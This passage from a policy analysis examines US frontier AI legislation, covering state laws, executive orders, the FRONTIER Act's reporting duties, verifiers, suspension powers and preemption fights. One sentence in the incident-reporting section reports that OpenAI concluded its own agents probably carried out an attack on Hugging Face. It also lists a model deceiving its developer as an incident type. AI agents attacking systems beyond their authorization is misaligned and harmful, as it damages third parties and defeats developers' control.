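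Many states, however, have kept legislating. S&P Global cites a count of 145 state AI laws in 2025, while a trade group counted 131. Almost all of those laws came before the order, so the totals, often cited as evidence that it hasn't deterred states, are less useful than the laws passed afterward. New York enacted the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Minnesota, Connecticut and California passed AI laws in 2026. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

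Ko and Stroud anticipate this objection. They argue that the number of laws is a poor measure, and that it is better to ask whether states pass fewer or weaker laws aimed at developers and frontier systems. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test without knowing which bills states would have passed otherwise.

The order seems to have deterred some states much more than others. Republicans control the legislatures in Utah, Arizona, Missouri and Louisiana, where members have political reasons to avoid a fight with Trump as well as money to lose. California and New York have not repealed their frontier laws. Since frontier developers operate nationally, the loss of Utah's bill changes little for a company that California already requires to publish a framework and report incidents.

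Deterrence may weaken further in 2027. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and won full control of six more state governments, as Lau and colleagues report.

### The argument for one national standard

The administration objects that 50 sets of rules would make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and slow the United States in its competition with China. Signing the order, Trump said of companies needing every state's approval, "All you need is one hostile actor." The order also accuses states of putting ideological bias into models and regulating beyond their borders.

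Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has a more practical complaint. Keith reports that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. States could also define AI products differently, so that the same service is covered by one state's law but not another's. Schruers says the goal should be a consistent national approach, rather than preemption for its own sake.

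His association estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends heavily on the association's own assumptions about productivity, so it is weak evidence of how much state laws cost.

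The argument about the burden of complying with state laws is also stronger for consumer AI than for frontier safety. The main duties in California's and New York's frontier safety laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they affect few start-ups. A large developer can meet both states' incident-reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Compliance would cost more if several states each required an audit against different standards.

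Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different rules and show Congress which ones work. He accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control over online child safety, deepfakes and fraud. The National Governors Association took a similar position on November 22, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Governors of both parties want the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states regulate how people use AI in areas they already govern.

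That division would give the federal government the main responsibility for frontier models, even though California and New York now impose more detailed public safety duties than it does. Few of the governors' objections to preemption would then apply to a federal law that matched or exceeded those duties.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It said states should keep their traditional powers over consumer protection, fraud and child safety, and it left out the executive order's threats to withhold money. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

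Ko and Stroud see the softer language as a change in presentation, because the framework did not rescind Executive Order 14365 and agencies kept working on it. They are right that the pressure on states remained. But the request to Congress also reflects the order's central weakness. The administration needs a federal statute to preempt most of the state laws it dislikes.

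## What a federal frontier AI statute would settle

In June 2026, two members of the House proposed giving frontier developers federal safety duties and overriding some state AI laws. Part of their proposal became the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It would also give the commerce secretary explicit power to stop a dangerous model. By early December neither chamber had voted on the bill, and one of its two authors was rewriting it.

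### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, says news of Mythos's hacking abilities helped persuade her.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a 269-page discussion draft, came out on June 4, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Besides rules for frontier developers, it covered school curricula, labor statistics, research and cybersecurity. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, including one to establish CAISI by statute.

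The draft's breadth made it hard to pass. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handles its subject. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bills assigned to the Science Committee cleared it, but that none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

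The rules for frontier developers went into the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House still had to refer it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The bill and the draft differ in several ways that news reports sometimes confuse.

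| | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Agency in charge | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Funding | $100 million a year authorized for fiscal 2027–29, plus fees | A registration fee |
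| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| Preemption of state law | Three years | No end date |
| Expiry | CAISI's section ends after three years | None |

### Whom the bill covers

Both texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and divides developers into three groups:

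- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report describes the model's intended uses and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments.
- Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it, and register with the Commerce Department. Every three months, they must normally send the department a summary of the risks from using their models internally.
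- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

Because the bill counts spending, it can cover a well-funded company with few customers, which the draft's $500 million revenue test would have excluded. But a company that spent billions on a model and earned less than $50 million over three years would still avoid the framework and the audit.

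The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's SB 53, including its thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes harm from information that is already public.

### The licensed verifiers

A company's annual audit checks whether it followed its own framework, which is easy to do if the framework is weak. The bill therefore has verifiers decide whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

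Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has $5 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The benefits far exceed the expected loss of $200 million, but the people who gain from the model may not be the ones it endangers, and nobody can measure a 1 percent chance of an unprecedented accident with much confidence.

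Verifiers must report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The bill penalizes a company for refusing the assessment or misrepresenting its response, but not for rejecting the recommendations. The under secretary could still write rules on when companies must make corrections.

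The companies would choose and hire their own verifiers, so a verifier might worry about losing a client. The bill guards against lenient reviews mainly by letting the under secretary revoke the license of a verifier that approves inadequate precautions. Injured people could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

### Incident reports and penalties

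A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that term. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so it would have had to report by July 23 at the latest. Under the draft's 15-day limit, it could have waited until August 4.

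The draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation. The bill keeps these terms for most of its duties. A 30-day violation could therefore cost a company up to $30 million. The table compares that amount with the revenue of three hypothetical developers.

| Annual revenue | Revenue in 30 days | Maximum penalty as a share of 30 days' revenue |
|---|---|---|
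| $500 million | $41 million | 73% |
| $5 billion | $411 million | 7% |
| $20 billion | $1.64 billion | 1.8% |

The penalty would be severe for a company that barely met the draft's definition of a large developer, but a company with $20 billion in revenue might rationally pay it to release a model a month before its competitors. Several violations at once would increase the penalty, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

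### The power to stop a model

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This goes beyond the state laws, which cannot stop a release. The secretary could use this power during training, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with CAISI give the government no power to intervene.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show that it had enough evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could face 10 years in prison.

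When Commerce used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave the company no detailed written explanation, according to Anthropic. LawAI sees a serious problem in using such powers, which Congress did not design for frontier AI, without giving the company due process, and argues that legislation should fix it quickly. The bill would require Commerce to give its reasons for a suspension and say what would end it.

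But courts generally could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose a model for six weeks, longer than the Anthropic models were unavailable, with no effective appeal outside the department. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a foreseeable risk of harm several years away could count as imminent if the risk itself is present today.

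The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the president much more clearly than current law does. But an administration could give a different reason for a restriction, such as ordinary export control policy, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

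### What would happen to state laws

The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still pass laws to protect children, set rules for companies that use AI, and apply general laws such as those against fraud.

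The preemption protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A company that trained a small, specialized model on biological data could therefore be exempt from both federal and state reporting requirements, even if its model could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The June draft's three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models had already met strong opposition. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the freeze, warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nearly half of the lawmakers were Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

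The introduced bill would preempt state laws in its three areas until Congress changed it. The earlier draft had limited preemption to three years, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote his state's failed frontier bill, was still objecting to that term on December 1. Keith reports him saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep laws that protected the public more. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had released a summary but not the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

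### Prospects after the midterms

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a single bill that recombined the pieces. Trahan's rewrite made that schedule unrealistic. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January expires with the current Congress, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The new Democratic majorities have a good reason to act. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, most voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their vote. In September, before the elections, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. But Democrats disagree on what to pass. In June, the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great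 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, they would probably use their own framework rather than the bipartisan deal.

They also have to decide which committees will write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the December 1 leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A special panel could write one coherent bill, but the existing committees might still have to approve it.

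President Trump is the larger obstacle. In June, the White House was skeptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In a February letter, it had told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which set duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act. The White House may have objected more to state regulation than to the duties themselves. Neither statement proves that Trump would veto a federal law.

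Preemption is the easiest thing for Democrats to offer Trump in exchange for the duties in the bill. Floor preemption makes the bill more attractive to Democrats and state governments, but gives Trump and the industry less reason to accept it. Democrats would also need Republican votes to end a filibuster or override a veto. They could attach the bill to a must-pass spending or defense bill, but Republican negotiators would still have to agree.

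### Competing bills

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bipartisan House bill on frontier safety, but members have proposed very different approaches:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban the release of an advanced model whose developer did not take part in Energy Department testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its tests.
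- A broad bill published by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn combines online safety for children, a ban on AI companions for minors and a risk-based framework for AI systems.
- Representative Don Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act concentrates on disclosure by frontier developers.
- Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a program for companies to experiment with AI under relaxed federal rules.
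- Representative Michael Baumgartner's American AI Leadership and Uniformity Act would write preemption of state AI laws into statute.
- Senator Bernie Sanders's AI Data Center Moratorium Act would pause the construction of new data centers.

Legisletter's *AI Regulation* lists the last four. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the government the most control over releases, because publishing its own framework would not be enough for a developer to proceed with a release.

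### What makes a statute last

A statute is harder to repeal than an executive order, but an administration can still deny it funding or decline to enforce it. Congress can make both more difficult when it writes the law.

| Design choice | Weakness of executive policy that it addresses | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit authority | Courts may reject a new use of an old statute | Commerce can regulate frontier developers and stop a model |
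| Multi-year funding | An office can lose its budget each year | Fees cover registration only |
| A home in an agency | A secretary can close an office that he created himself | Creates an under secretary but does not mention CAISI |
| Adjustable thresholds | A new president can discard an order's definitions overnight | Commerce can raise the thresholds by rule, but not lower them |
| Deadlines | Agencies may not finish before the presidency changes | 180 days for the main rules |
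| Rights to sue | A president can tell the attorney general not to enforce a policy | State attorneys general can also sue |
| Expiry date, or none | A president can end an order on any day | No expiry date |

The draft is stronger than the bill on funding. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the maximum NIST was told to spend on it in fiscal 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also let CAISI charge verifiers and large developers fees and spend that revenue without a further appropriation, so the office could keep some staff through a budget dispute.

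A statute would also make CAISI harder to close, but the draft's provision establishing it would expire after three years. If Congress had enacted the draft in December 2026, CAISI would have lost its statutory basis in December 2029, during the next president's first year. A new administration could then have let the office close without asking Congress to repeal anything.

Deadlines work best when companies' duties start without further action by an agency. The bill requires large developers to publish frameworks within a year of enactment, even if Commerce has not finished its rules. But the deadline for very large developers to hire a verifier is a year after Commerce first licenses one that can take the work. A president who opposed the system could delay it by leaving license applications unanswered.

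The schedule is slow even if nobody obstructs it. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, and Commerce finished its rules in September and licensed the first verifier at the end of that year, companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. The first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029, under a new president.

The bill provides for state enforcement because Trump was able to suspend the TikTok law by telling the attorney general not to enforce it. A state attorney general who joined the reporting system could sue a developer even if the federal government refused to. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop. An administration friendly to the company could therefore bring its own case and settle for very little. Congress could prevent that by letting the state's case continue, although the company might then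 have to defend itself in two courts.

### The case against legislating now

Critics of early legislation argue that Congress would be writing definitions for a technology it does not yet understand. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to consider such improvements, but allows it only to raise the threshold.

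The usual reply is to put broad duties in the statute and let someone else update the details. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Licensing verifiers would help with testing, which changes quickly, but not with a threshold that Commerce cannot lower. A later administration could also use its discretion to license lenient verifiers.

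Another objection is that Congress may replace stronger state laws with a weak federal one. The introduced bill would do so in some respects. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But the bill's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and no state law gives officials a comparable power to stop a model. Whether the public would be better protected depends on how well Commerce used its power to stop models.

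A federal minimum would let states keep their stronger rules, but it would not give companies the single national standard they want. It could also be hard to apply. If a state required faster incident reports but weaker audits than federal law, a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group EPIC, told Keith's panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. That would reduce the differences between state and federal law, but Congress would have to pass a stricter bill.

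Companies may also shape the text, because they know the technology better than most members of Congress do. The industry group NetChoice objected that the draft's audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act then reserved licensed verification for very large developers and dropped whistleblower protection. But it also shortened the reporting deadline and added emergency orders, so the changes seem mixed for the industry. Delaying a statute would not remove the companies' influence, because they are writing the standards themselves under the White House Accord.

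An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider a law that had become outdated or that companies had weakened. It would also give those companies another chance to weaken the law, and a majority in either chamber could let the law lapse. Congress could reduce these risks by letting only the preemption clause expire, while keeping the duty to report incidents. States would regain their power to regulate if Congress did nothing, which would give the industry a reason to support renewal.

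The best argument for relying on the executive branch is still its speed and flexibility. Any change to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would require notice and comment and then at least another 180 days. A statute passed in 2023 might have focused on the wrong dangers and taken years to correct.

But incident reporting does not need that much flexibility. Whatever the next generation of AI looks like, the government will want to know about stolen weights or a model that has escaped control. Congress could require those reports now and leave the harder question of acceptable risk for later. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. If it waits for a serious accident, members may have to write the law in a few weeks, with less evidence about smaller incidents than mandatory reports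 would have given them.
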